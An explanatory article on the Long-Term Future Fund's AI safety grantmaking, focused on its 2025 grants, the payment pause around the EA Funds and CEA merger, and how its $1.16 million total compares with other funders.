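# The Long-Term Future Fund's AI safety grants in 2025 and how they were reported

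## The fund and its payout reports before 2025

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and gave them out in small grants, mostly to people working to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026. By EA Funds' count at the closure, it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each.

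EA Funds ran the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) alongside funds for animal welfare, global health and the infrastructure of effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the ways of giving that do the most good. EA Funds says it began in early 2017, when the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) built it as a donation platform. By 2023 its legal parent was Effective Ventures (EV), so a gift to the LTFF was legally a gift to EV.

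The Long-Term Future Fund's stated aims went well beyond AI, but in practice it funded a narrower range of work. In late 2020 the fund described its job as improving the long-term course of civilisation by making grants against global catastrophic risks, especially AI and pandemics, and by supporting longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. In August 2025 Caleb Parikh, who led the fund in its last years, answered the forum question *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI*. He wrote that grants outside AI and biosecurity were rare, and that biosecurity grants had lately become fairly rare too.

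### Donors and managers

Anyone could donate to the fund, but Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation, provided about 45% of its money in 2022, as Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported in *April 2023* (2023). Asya Bergal also chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 EA Funds announced a plan to separate the two organisations, and Bergal prepared to step down as chair. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy offered two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024) that donors used up the whole match. On 3 July 2023 the fund had only $992,870.53 in reserve, enough for roughly one month of grants at that spring's pace.

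The fund managers, who decided the grants, mostly had other jobs. In late 2020 they were five volunteers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. By spring 2021 Bergal was chair, and the fund had begun to bring in temporary "guest managers", including Daniel Eth, who returned in that role in 2023. Linchuan Zhang joined around the start of 2022 and by 2024 worked full-time for EA Funds, mainly on the LTFF. Parikh, who already headed EA Funds, succeeded Bergal as chair. Habryka remained a manager from the volunteer period to the end.

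The Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time grantmakers partly on principle. Its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it paid for, such as research, policy or running an organisation. In the fund's view, full-time grantmakers lose contact with that work and find it hard to form a conviction about an overlooked idea. While advertising for a new chair, the fund admitted that relying on part-timers made it less reliable and less consistent, and meant that managers seldom had time to give applicants detailed feedback.

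### Why individuals and new projects

When the fund opened, few others made grants in AI safety. Larger funders arrived later, but many do not make small grants, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project runs. Someone thinking of starting an organisation has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a secure job. The LTFF aimed to fill that gap, and in a 2021 discussion of its reporting rules, EA Funds said it wanted the fund to become "a good default funding source for individuals and new organizations".

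A default funder that takes applications from anyone also receives them from people whom better-informed funders have turned down. Gleave raised this worry about doctoral students in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), an early payout report. Gleave reasoned that most good candidates can get money from a university or a government, so those who apply to a small fund are disproportionately the ones others rejected. Gleave still backed $250,000 for one student, Amon Elders, because British funding rules after Brexit had shut Elders out of most of the usual sources, so the rejections would not have been about quality.

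Two kinds of grant recur throughout the fund's records. One is the upskilling grant, which lets a person study or train for AI safety work. In March 2023, for example, Rusheb Shah received $50,000 for six months of self-study and collaboration with researchers on technical AI safety. The fund's stated purpose for such grants was to get capable people to learn about the problem and perhaps move their careers into it, and nobody expected the grants to pay for finished research.

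Field-building grants support people and organisations that bring newcomers into the field or help them once they are in it. In June 2022 the LTFF gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that paired aspiring alignment researchers with established ones. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Parikh's reasons were that junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research when the programme was founded, with some finding a mentor only by sending cold emails, and that the programme had far more qualified applicants than places. Its weakness was that it led less naturally than an internship to a job with a manager, and many of its graduates later applied to the LTFF for money to work independently.

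### Two payout reports

A payout report was the fund's account of its grants over a period. It gave totals, named most recipients and explained some of the decisions. The early reports were detailed. The May 2021 report covers only 27 grants, worth $1,650,795, and gives several hundred words to some of them. In it, Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year might free a doctoral student for two to eight more productive hours a week, which works out at $50 to $200 an hour. Gleave would be very keen to pay $50 for an hour of a junior researcher's time, but would lean against paying $200.

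The fund stopped reporting in that much detail as it grew. Bergal recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. (The May 2021 report puts spending for the same year at $1.4 million.) From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million.

Two later reports, one labeled April 2023 and the other covering May 2023 to March 2024, describe the fund at this larger scale. Together they cover 27 months and about half of all the money the fund ever gave out.

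| | April 2023 report | May 2023 to March 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to April 2023 (16 months) | 11 months |
| Recommended | $13.0 million | $6,290,550 |
| Paid out | $12.16 million | $5,363,105 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate, without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Acceptance rate, with desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

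(A desk rejection is a refusal at first reading, without a full evaluation.) Monthly spending fell by more than a third, from about $760,000 to $490,000, because the fund made fewer grants; the average grant hardly changed. The fund's managers had raised the funding bar, the level of expected value that an application must reach, at the end of 2022, when money for longtermist projects became scarcer. They estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. They raised it several more times as the fund's own cash ran low. It peaked around September 2023, and by the time of the second report they had lowered it to roughly its early-2023 level.

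The April 2023 report opens with totals and news about the fund's finances. Longer write-ups follow, sorted by the manager who evaluated the grant, and then a table lists each remaining grant's recipient, purpose, amount and month. Appendices explain who could apply and how the fund set stipends (often at about 70% of what the person would earn in industry). Only fifteen grants have a write-up, including three the fund had not yet paid, but the write-ups are candid. For example, Habryka explains a $220,000 grant to the researcher Alexander Turner even though he strongly disagrees with the direction of Turner's research. Turner had kept producing more insight than Habryka expected from that direction, and Habryka thought work that proves a funder partly wrong was especially worth rewarding.

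Some of the report's figures are inconsistent. The header gives total grants of $12.6 million, but the text gives $12.16 million as the amount paid. A retreat for the winners of one research contest is listed at $72,000 in the highlights and $54,543 in the write-up, and the report doesn't explain the difference. The header is dated 1 April 2023, but the text cites reserves from July, so the report appeared at least two months after its period ended.

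For the following eleven months, Zhang wrote up a handful of highlighted grants, seven in the fullest version Zhang and colleagues published. One went to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites and other shared resources for people in AI safety. It received $99,330 for a year, including $66,000 for stipends. The manager in charge of the application strongly supported it. Habryka was not especially enthusiastic about any single project, but had heard from many people the group had helped and believed that good infrastructure often works in such diffuse ways. Some managers thought that around fifteen projects were too many for so small a team. They also doubted the quality of the output and feared that newcomers who discovered AI safety through these websites might be unimpressed by the whole field.

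Two managers who looked closely at the application were not convinced that it met the bar, but it passed a vote. Zhang explains that, as a rule of thumb, the fund leans towards making a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are more or less neutral, because individual enthusiasm is better than consensus at finding the rare grant that succeeds greatly. This case seems to stretch the rule, since the two unconvinced managers were not quite neutral. Zhang also warns in a footnote that the highlighted grants are probably not typical of the fund's average grant, let alone of the ones that only just passed.

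### Private grants

Some recipients are not named in these reports, or do not appear at all. On 13 November 2021, *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021) announced that applicants could decline a public report ("abergal" is Bergal's forum name). Declining would very rarely affect the decision for individuals and new organisations, but it might slightly lower an established organisation's chances. If the managers felt uneasy about making a grant privately with donors' money, they might ask to pass the application to a private donor. EA Funds made the change because several people had said the reports put them off applying. Someone asking for help with their mental health, for instance, might not want a future employer to read about it.

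Donors objected at once. One suggested publishing at least the type and total of the hidden grants, and another feared that donations would disappear into "mysterious black holes". EA Funds' new interim head answered that the funds mostly suited donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement, and that private grants went to private funders. A commenter replied that Giving What We Can, a group that encourages charitable giving, was recommending the same funds to "most people", who have no way to judge the managers. The commenter's point is fair. The assurance about private funders also does not fit the later record well, since the April 2023 report lists 52 grantees who had asked not to be reported publicly, with grants totalling $1.41 million, and only two grants that the fund referred elsewhere.

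The next report gives separate figures for anonymous and omitted grants. Twenty-five grantees, who received $790,251, asked for anonymity, and the table lists their grants without names. Another 13, who received $529,819, asked to be left out altogether. The published total seems to include both groups. If it does, about a quarter of the money went to recipients whom an outside reader cannot identify, and the public entries add up to about a tenth less than the total.

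Zhang had come to like anonymous grants less. In the write-up of a $17,000 anonymous grant for research on the security of new biotechnology, Zhang accepts that secrecy made sense in that case but suspects that other grantees ask for it because having a public funder is inconvenient. Zhang writes that each grantee's choice is understandable but that the practice makes it harder for everyone to judge the fund. At least one other fund manager disagreed.

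### The grants database

EA Funds also kept a public list of grants, separate from the payout reports. Parikh launched it in October 2022. *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022), posted under Parikh's forum handle, says that each entry gives the fund, the recipient, the amount and a short summary of the project. By 2025 EA Funds' *Grants Database* held 1,591 grants from all its funds, which visitors could filter or download as a spreadsheet.

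The database doesn't show why the fund made each grant, how many people applied, how many the fund refused or how much went to grantees who wanted no public record. Readers need a payout report for all of that. Parikh knew this was a trade-off. Parikh thought the old reports were excellent, but they were slow to appear and took a lot of managers' time, which was better spent on evaluating applications. New entries could go into the database soon after each payment. To keep some of what the reports had offered, Parikh suggested that managers could pick a few grants each month and explain them. The highlights in the 2024 report look like a less frequent version of that.

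## How an application became a grant in 2025

Before an applicant to the LTFF received any money, the fund managers had to approve the project. Staff at Effective Ventures (EV), the fund's legal parent, then had to approve the recipient and the legal side of the grant. The best-documented delays of 2025 came from EV, because it was closing down.

Anyone could apply at any time of year through an online form. According to EA Funds' web page for applicants, *We fund outstanding projects focused on social impact*, grants usually ranged from $5,000 to $100,000 and could go to individuals, non-profits or academic institutions. EA Funds assigned each application to one fund manager, who often sent the applicant questions and checked references. The other managers voted, and the fund's chair and outside advisers reviewed the evaluation. The chair then sent the applicant a decision, which still depended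 on legal review.

EA Funds gave that account before 2025, but the outline still held in April 2025, when *EA Funds and CEA are merging* described the process again. That post was by calebp, Zachary Robinson, who was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and Oscar Howie, its chief of staff (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025). Formally, the managers could only recommend a grant. Effective Ventures (EV) then carried out due diligence and checked that the payment was lawful. EV's British charity made grants only where they clearly served its own charitable purposes, as EV's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) explains, and its grant agreements required recipients to obey the relevant laws and regulations.

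EA Funds gave grantees a checklist of documents to prepare for due diligence. To prevent fraud, CEA ran a similar check for its own grants to local effective altruism groups, asking for bank details and information about conflicts of interest. The LTFF's check probably included much the same questions.

Few people did this work full-time. In April 2025 EA Funds had an eight-figure annual turnover but only two full-time employees.

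### The first-quarter round

Until the end of 2024 the LTFF considered applications as they arrived. On 20 December, Linch (Linchuan Zhang's forum name), calebp and Habryka (2024) announced a trial of fixed rounds in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*. Applicants had until 15 February 2025 to apply. The fund's managers promised decisions by 31 March and expected to pay out most of the money by 30 April. People who could not wait could use a fast track, but the managers warned that the bar there would be substantially higher.

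They gave three reasons for the change. First, they wanted to reset the funding bar. They thought there were now many more good projects to fund, while money for them had become scarcer and less flexible, and that comparing applications side by side would help them decide where to set the bar. They also wanted to give donors clearer feedback on what their donations achieved, and to give applicants a predictable date for an answer.

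Asya Bergal, the fund's former chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund had not stayed fast and reliable as it grew. The median reply took 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a small number of applicants waited a very long time. Some had complained publicly of unanswered emails and waits of up to four months. A funding round gave applicants a more certain reply date rather than a quick reply, since someone who applied on the day it was announced could wait 101 days and still hear on time.

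The managers separately told applicants already in the queue that they aimed to reply to all of them before 1 February. They expected to fund only the most urgent applications immediately and to move most of the other promising ones into the round.

The announcement invited work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, and the managers expected a clear majority of the grants to concern AI. They listed research, support for other people's work, field-building and better global governance of new technologies. Caleb Parikh was more specific in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025), posted the day before the deadline. Parikh wanted applications from people who would explain AI threats to the public, secure AI systems in ways the companies would probably neglect, or work out how to get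 useful safety research from a powerful AI system that is scheming against its users. Parikh also asked for analyses of which safety research agendas AI systems could best take on, for instance because the work splits into small questions with answers that are easy to check. The list also included new organisations that needed seed money and people changing careers to do any of this work. Parikh added that other managers would favour different projects.

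The deadline was flexible. On the forum LessWrong, a manager promised not to throw out an application that came in on the 16th. Readers had trouble with the announcement's link to the fast track. On the first day, Brian Tan reported that it led to a missing page. Parikh replied that it should now work. On 14 February another reader, Jan Betley, found it broken again and asked for another way to use the fast track, but nobody answered in the thread.

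The fund does not appear to have published how many people applied in the round, how many succeeded or when applicants heard back, so it is unknown whether the managers met their dates. If the fund published none of this, the round did little to give donors the clearer feedback they were supposed to get from it.

The trial probably ended after one round. When a reader asked in February about the next one, Parikh answered "probably sometime next quarter". The merger with CEA and a halt to payments came the next quarter, and EA Funds' notices about them mention continuous applications and cut-off dates but no round.

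### Cases near the funding bar

A few weeks before announcing the round, the Long-Term Future Fund published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a list of nine grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. The managers fictionalised every entry to protect the applicants, so none describes a real grant exactly. All nine predate 2025, and the amounts run from $6,000 to $175,000. Seven concern AI and two biological threats.

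One entry is a $60,000 stipend for six months of independent research on how language models represent past and future. It addresses the worry that a model might behave well during training and differently afterwards, which would require some sense of which situation it is in. The applicant had published in major machine-learning venues and expanded a volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. Another applicant, who had a full-time job in industry, asked for $6,000 to spend weekends writing readable Python programs to replace small parts of a tool for interpreting language models. A third asked for $50,000 to run an AI safety community in Southeast Asia for a year. The community had grown from 20 members to over 250, and 45% of the people it contacted stayed involved.

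None of these applicants looks weak on paper, so the fund's difficulty near its funding bar was evidently choosing among competent people with plausible plans. The post doesn't explain how the managers chose. Each entry describes the project, the applicant's record and what the money would buy, but omits the kind of argument for or against funding that the old payout reports gave.

A commenter asked which of the nine examples in the post had passed. The post is ambiguous. Its introduction mentions both acceptances and rejections, but its closing lines place all the examples "at or just below" the threshold. The commenter also asked whether a rejected project would have been funded if its budget had been 10% to 25% smaller, and whether the fund often paid for a minimal version of a proposal. Answers to these questions would probably be the most useful to applicants, but the managers had written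 the list mainly to show donors what kind of project an extra donation would pay for.

They also argued more broadly to donors in late 2024 that the LTFF filled gaps left by larger funders. They said Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, far more than a single researcher needs. A new Schmidt Futures programme on the science of AI safety excluded research on catastrophic risks. Schemes from the British government's AI safety institute and from OpenAI often had high minimum grants, and such schemes tended not to last. On Manifund, a website where projects ask for money in public, applicants have no guarantee that a funder will read their proposal and can't share anything in confidence.

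The LTFF's managers argued that it did several jobs that almost nobody else did at scale. The fund paid junior safety researchers outside universities and AI companies, and it helped people change careers. It supported experts who might hesitate to criticise an AI company if they depended on one for a salary. It also backed odd or unfashionable projects early, including ones that other funders avoided for fear of bad publicity. The managers reckoned that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work, and that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to do these jobs properly.

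The managers conceded part of the counter-argument. Training courses and mentoring programmes such as MATS (formerly SERI MATS) had taken over some of the work of bringing in newcomers, so the managers expected to make fewer grants to beginners and more to people who were mid-career or could already do useful research. In a typical MATS cohort, more than two thirds of participants applied to the LTFF for money. One commenter, who called the fund a default choice for donations, asked whether it should go further, leaving most early-career grants to Open Philanthropy and spending its own money on what Open Philanthropy would not fund.

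That seems a reasonable division of labour, provided Open Philanthropy would have funded those people. More basically, the managers' argument supports having some fund of this kind, but doesn't show that the LTFF was doing the job well. They acknowledged that it was not a complete case for donating. They also said speed was one of the fund's merits, but admitted that its response times varied.

### The August end date

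While the first-quarter round was open, applicants noticed on the application page that the LTFF and its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure could not make grants that ended after 31 August 2025. Since the managers planned to pay most grants by the end of April, a project might have had only about four months to spend the money, although many of the fund's stipends ran for six months or longer.

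On 5 February a reader named Pip Foweraker asked whether grantees would have to return any money they had left at the end of August. Tan, who had first seen the note around December and had expected it to disappear, asked on 10 February whether it applied to the whole round. Parikh replied the next day that EA Funds had just managed to lift the limit for the LTFF, and that nobody with an active project would have to return money. Parikh expected the form to be updated within a week, but the deadline was four days away. On 14 February another applicant, Kai Williams, pointed out that the form still gave the August date. On the afternoon of the 15th, the last day to apply, Tan reported that the form now applied the limit only to the infrastructure fund.

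Linda Linsefors could not think of any explanation for the restriction and asked what had caused it, but nobody replied. The most likely cause is EV's closure. EV's trustees had decided in November 2023 to move all their projects into independent organisations, and may not have wanted to make commitments that would outlast their role. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the note listed only two funds and left out the Animal Welfare Fund, which had the same parent organisation.

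### The merger and the payment pause

On 30 April 2025 EA Funds and CEA announced that they would leave EV together, as a single organisation called CEA, with 1 July as the target date. The two had been one project until 2020. calebp and colleagues argued that EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA, which was hiring its own finance, legal and operations staff, than alone. They acknowledged that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get money, and that they could not entirely rule out bias towards CEA among grantmakers working within it.

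The formal steps hardly changed. The managers would still recommend grants, CEA would take over the checks from EV, and money given to the LTFF could still go only to LTFF grants. Open Philanthropy, once a major donor to the LTFF, now helped cover EA Funds' running costs but not its grants.

The move stopped payments. EV and CEA would process no new grant recommendations from 1 June to 31 July, and requests that arrived after 9 May would wait until August at the earliest. Applicants had nine days from the announcement to apply before the cut-off. On 5 May, Nicole S and calebp (2025) added another condition in *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June*. Grantees whom the managers recommended by 1 June also had to complete due diligence by 10 June, or they would not receive the money before August.

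Karla Still, who was thinking of applying to the infrastructure fund, could not tell whether "processing" included evaluation. Nicole S answered that managers would keep evaluating applications through the summer and that only due diligence and payment would stop. But Nicole S could not estimate Still's chances of hearing back by mid-August, because that depended on how much time the managers had.

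Another reader, who had received a recommendation on 31 May and sent in the due diligence documents on 2 June, asked whether payment would come during the pause. Both dates were well within the limits, so under the published rule it should have. The only public reply was that someone would follow up by private message.

The planned exit from EV, which had made applicants wait two months, did not happen in 2025. EA Funds did join CEA on 1 July, but both remained inside EV. In February 2026, CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* gave early to mid-2026 as the new target.

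Payments could resume in August. The Animal Welfare Fund's *Payout recommendations from July to December 2025* describes a return to full volume for the rest of the year, but the LTFF and the infrastructure fund gave priority to American non-profits with 501(c)(3) tax-exempt status and to charities registered in Britain. In an undated notice on its website, EA Funds cited "operational reasons" following the pause and asked everyone else, including individuals, to allow extra time. The same page still described grants as "usually granted within 21 days".

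This order of priority hurt individuals most, and the LTFF existed largely to serve them. Parikh later said that some grants, including those to individuals, were legally complex for CEA. It is unclear how long the priority lasted.

CEA's February 2026 report describes the LTFF as in "maintenance mode" until it could hire a full-time chair. In April 2026, Loic Watine, who had become director of EA Funds in January, admitted that some applicants had "waited too long for decisions", particularly where staff were stretched. He did not say which funds they had applied to.

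## What the fund paid out in 2025, and to whom

The public record shows 20 LTFF grants for 2025, totaling $1,156,340. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who pays for AI safety work, takes the count from EA Funds' grants database. An earlier version, posted on the EA Forum shortly before the fund closed, put the total at $3 million. The lower total is far better supported. It may be somewhat too low, but no likely omission is large enough to bring it near $3 million.

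### Two figures in one bulletin

The $3 million was a guess. In a footnote, the compiler explained that past payouts had been higher, that the fund had not posted a payout report in a long time, and that it was in a transitional period. These reasons support a low figure, but not $3 million in particular, and they would apply equally well to a forecast for 2026. The entry did not include the number of grants.

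By 1 November 2026 Manifund had replaced the guess with a count. The bulletin now lists the money, rounded to $1.2 million, under the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which EA Funds launched when the LTFF closed. The exact sum and a cross-check are in a footnote. EA Funds' web pages still contain the data for a chart of the LTFF's payouts, although the fund's page no longer shows the chart. For 2025 the chart data and the database match to the dollar.

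EA Funds produced both the chart and the database, so their agreement on 2025 is not independent confirmation. It is more informative, though, because the two differ elsewhere. Over the fund's whole life, the chart has 823 grants worth $35.5 million, while the database has 700 worth $30.6 million. For 2026, the chart has 18 grants worth $1.52 million, while the database has 13 worth $0.69 million. The chart evidently includes grants that the database lacks, but none for 2025.

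### What could be missing

Private grants are the most likely cause of the lifetime gap of about 123 grants and $4.9 million. According to the report by Bergal and colleagues and the one after it, 65 grantees who received about $1.94 million in total kept their grants private from January 2022 to March 2024. Those grants account for about half of the missing grants and 40% of the missing money. The rest could be private grants from other periods, or grants that nobody entered.

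If the chart counts private grants, the LTFF made none in 2025, which would be slightly surprising. At the 2023–24 rate of 13 in 141, a set of 20 grants would include no private ones about one time in seven. At the 2022–23 rate, it would be closer to one in thirty. So one or two private grants may be missing from both records, which would matter to anyone compiling a list of recipients but would hardly change the total. Even if the 2025 records were missing the same share of money as the database is overall, about 14%, the true total would be only $1.34 million.

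Late entries are a more serious worry. In the second half of October 2026, EA Funds added seven grants from the first quarter of that year to the database, more than doubling its total for 2026. Grants can therefore take more than half a year to appear, and a few from late 2025 could still be missing. However, the chart seems to include grants before the database does, and it shows no sign of missing grants from late 2025.

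The $3 million might also have been closer to what the managers approved than to what EA Funds paid. The payment pause in June and July, and the priority for registered charities afterwards, could have created a backlog. In the past the difference was modest. Recipients got about 6% less than the managers had recommended in the period to April 2023, and 15% less in the next period. The two figures for 2025 are consistent only if EA Funds paid out less than 40% of what the managers approved, and most of the rest should then have been paid in 2026. But even if the managers had approved every grant on the 2026 chart a year earlier, the two years would total only $2.7 million.

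(It isn't entirely clear that $1.16 million is the amount paid, either. EA Funds describes the database as a list of grants it has recommended. If some of the 20 recipients never received their money, the amount paid would be lower still.)

### The parent charity's accounts

Audited accounts provide a rougher check. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* puts EA Funds' grantmaking at £2,579,974, or about $3.3 million. That figure covers all EA Funds programmes, including animal welfare and global poverty, and the report does not list the LTFF separately. If the LTFF had spent $1.16 million through the British charity that year, it would have accounted for about a third of the total, which is much more plausible than the nine tenths or so implied by spending of $3 million.

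This doesn't settle the matter, because the accounts cover only January to June of 2025 and leave out Effective Ventures' American charity, which also handled projects for the group. A large part of the LTFF's money could have gone through the United States. A year starting in mid-2024 would also include some of the fund's busier months, so $3 million could be correct for that period. There is no sign that the bulletin's compiler used such a year.

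The accounts are more useful on unpaid grants. The British charity records a grant once it has given the recipient a valid expectation of the money, so grants promised but not yet paid appear as commitments. On 30 June 2025, a month into the payment pause, these came to £183,457 (about $250,000) for the entire charity, down from £2.7 million two years earlier. The British charity therefore did not have a large backlog of promised LTFF grants that summer. However, the accounts would not show recommendations that had not yet become promises, which are exactly the ones the pause would have held back.

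### Twenty grants

The average grant in 2025 was $57,817, about 50% more than the $38,000 average in the 2023–24 report. With only 20 grants, a couple of large ones could account for the whole increase, so the higher average doesn't show that the fund moved towards larger projects. If two recipients got $250,000 each, for example, the other 18 would average about $36,500, slightly less than the 2023–24 average.

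In 2025 the fund paid fewer than two grants a month, down from nearly 13 a month in the eleven months to March 2024. Monthly spending fell by about 80%, from $488,000 to $96,000. The pause accounts for little of the drop, since ten months of grants at the earlier rate would have totalled almost $4.9 million. A shortage of cash is not a convincing explanation either, because the fund still had around $3.7 million when it closed.

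The first-quarter round now looks small too. The public record lists only 20 grants for all of 2025, including those for urgent applications and everything EA Funds paid after the summer. Unless many of the round's grants were private or unpaid, it funded at most 20 projects and probably fewer.

At the managers' rate of ten person-years of work per $1 million, the 2025 grants paid for between 11 and 12 person-years. The fund was operating at roughly the level its managers had told donors was inadequate.

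Fewer grants also meant fewer chances of a great success. When EA Funds announced TAIF, it argued that most early-stage grants achieve little and that an occasional "home run" makes up for the rest. The LTFF's managers had reasoned similarly when they let one colleague's enthusiasm be enough to approve an application. Nobody knows how rare home runs are, but if the rate were one in 50, a fund making 141 grants would have a 94% chance of at least one, and a fund making 20 would have a 33% chance. By this reasoning, 2025 was probably a poor year even if the managers chose as well as ever.

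### Individuals, organisations and results

The totals can't confirm that most of the 2025 money went to individuals and new projects. An average of $58,000 would fit either a researcher's stipend for about six months or a small organisation's first project. Manifund counts the grants without naming the recipients or dividing them into research, upskilling and field-building, and EA Funds published no payout report with those details. Readers have to go through the database entry by entry to find names and purposes.

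Readers can also look up recipients in *Trace*, Manifund's database of AI safety grants from many funders. Manifund compiles it from public sources, so it is not an independent check on the LTFF's total. A grant that EA Funds did not make public would most likely be missing from it too.

According to its accounts, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) gave £756,219 to 224 individuals in the year to June 2025. The year before, it gave £1,678,591 to 241. The number of recipients fell by 7% and the total by 55%, so the average per person dropped from about £7,000 to £3,400. Larger grants to individuals, such as the LTFF's stipends, seem to have become much rarer.

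These figures cover every project in the charity, including CEA and the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Most of the 224 recipients must have received payments much smaller than a typical LTFF grant. The drop could therefore have come from another project, or EA Funds could have started to pay more individuals through the American charity. Still, money for individuals was already shrinking before August 2025, when EA Funds began to prioritise registered charities.

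The accounts also list some of the institutions that received money. One is CEEALAR, a centre in Blackpool, England, where people can stay while they study or work on effective altruism projects. It received £145,174 in the year to June 2025 and nothing in the year before. Two AI safety research organisations, the Alignment Research Center and FAR AI, received £173,196 and £78,717 respectively in the year to June 2024, but the accounts list no payment to either in the following year.

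These can't be assumed to be LTFF grants, because the same list includes gifts that donors directed to particular charities through Giving What We Can's platform and grants from EA Funds' other programmes. CEEALAR might have received LTFF money, but it would also suit the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, and the payment could have been made in 2024, so its listing is only a lead to check against the database.

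There is even less evidence about results. The British charity's trustees write that grant recipients provide progress reports and can discuss their work with the grantmakers, so EA Funds probably holds some account of what the 2025 grants achieved. The public database has no field for this information, so readers have to trace a recipient's later work to learn whether a researcher finished a paper or a newcomer found a job in AI safety. An acknowledgement in a paper would help, but it often doesn't show which year's grant paid for the research.

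### Beside the other funders

By 2025 the LTFF provided a very small share of AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest funder. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and directs their money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, which the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn paid for in 2025. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also funds animal welfare. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to fill urgent funding gaps, and Schmidt Sciences mainly supports academic research. Manifund gives these figures for 2025, and the averages are calculated from them.

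| Funder | Total for 2025 | Grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.8 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | not given | |
| SFF | $34.3 million | 88 | $390,000 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | not given | |
| AISTOF | about $15 million | not given | |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $5.9 million | 144 projects | $41,000 |
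| LTFF | $1.16 million | 20 | $58,000 |

The LTFF's share is about 0.2% of the money in the table. Its share of the grants is larger, around 4% where the bulletin gives a number, because most of the other funders make much larger grants.

The totals are not strictly comparable, though the differences don't change the LTFF's place at the bottom. Coefficient Giving's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and is $324 million without it. But Coefficient Giving has said that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, so its public database is also incomplete. AISTOF's total is an estimate. SFF's is the amount its evaluators recommended, and in 2025 SFF also began to offer some recipients matching pledges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains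 that these pledges commit the funder to match outside donations at a set rate. Some money may be counted twice, since AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund.

Manifund is the most awkward comparison for the LTFF, whose managers had claimed to be filling a gap. In 2025, 144 projects received money through Manifund's website, about seven times as many as the LTFF funded. They received $41,000 on average, almost exactly the LTFF's lifetime average per grant. AISTOF alone gave $1.75 million to 17 recipients through its Manifund account, more than the LTFF's entire recorded total for the year.

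Applicants to Manifund had to make their plans public, so it could not fully replace the LTFF. Someone who wanted to criticise an AI company without announcing it first would have had good reason to prefer the LTFF, but the LTFF was making fewer than two grants a month.

Newcomers who wanted to retrain were also in a difficult position. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, later became a major source of small grants. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, nearly all of it in 2026. In 2025 it made just 17 grants totaling $9,516, or about $560 each.

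## What was published about 2025, and why the fund closed

The LTFF appears to have published no payout report for 2025 or any other period after March 2024, so donors who wanted to know where their money went had only the grants database. The managers do not seem to have explained the gap publicly, and Parikh does not mention payout reports in the closure announcement. In EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021), the managers attributed their shorter write-ups to a growing number of grants and a lack of time. That explanation does not automatically apply to 2025, when the fund made far fewer grants.

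Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), a page on a site that checks grant records against public sources, reproduces the database entry for Liam Patell, who received $45,000 in the second quarter of 2025. The stated purpose is a "3-month stipend to do independent AI governance research". From an entry like this, donors could see who got the money, roughly when and for what kind of work, and could then look for anything the recipient had published.

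The entry is one line long and does not explain the decision. A payout report might have given donors the question Patell planned to study, any doubts the managers had, and the reason for the amount. At the 70% of industry pay that the fund often used in 2023, $15,000 a month corresponds to an industry salary of roughly $257,000 a year. There may be an ordinary reason for this, such as research expenses included in the sum.

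A list of 20 grants also can't show how selective the fund was. Those grants could have gone to a third of 60 applicants, or to a few of 600, with almost everyone else rejected or never considered. Donors had a practical reason to want the number of applicants, because an extra donation helps only if a fund is limited by money, and the LTFF's closing balance suggests that it wasn't.

### The Animal Welfare Fund's report

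EA Funds' animal fund went through the same payment pause as the LTFF but still published its figures. The table compares those in EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026) with the LTFF's public record for the whole of 2025.

| | Animal Welfare Fund, July to December | LTFF, all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | $2,482,552 (21 grants) | not published |
| Paid | $944,428 (11 grants) | $1,156,340 (20 grants) |
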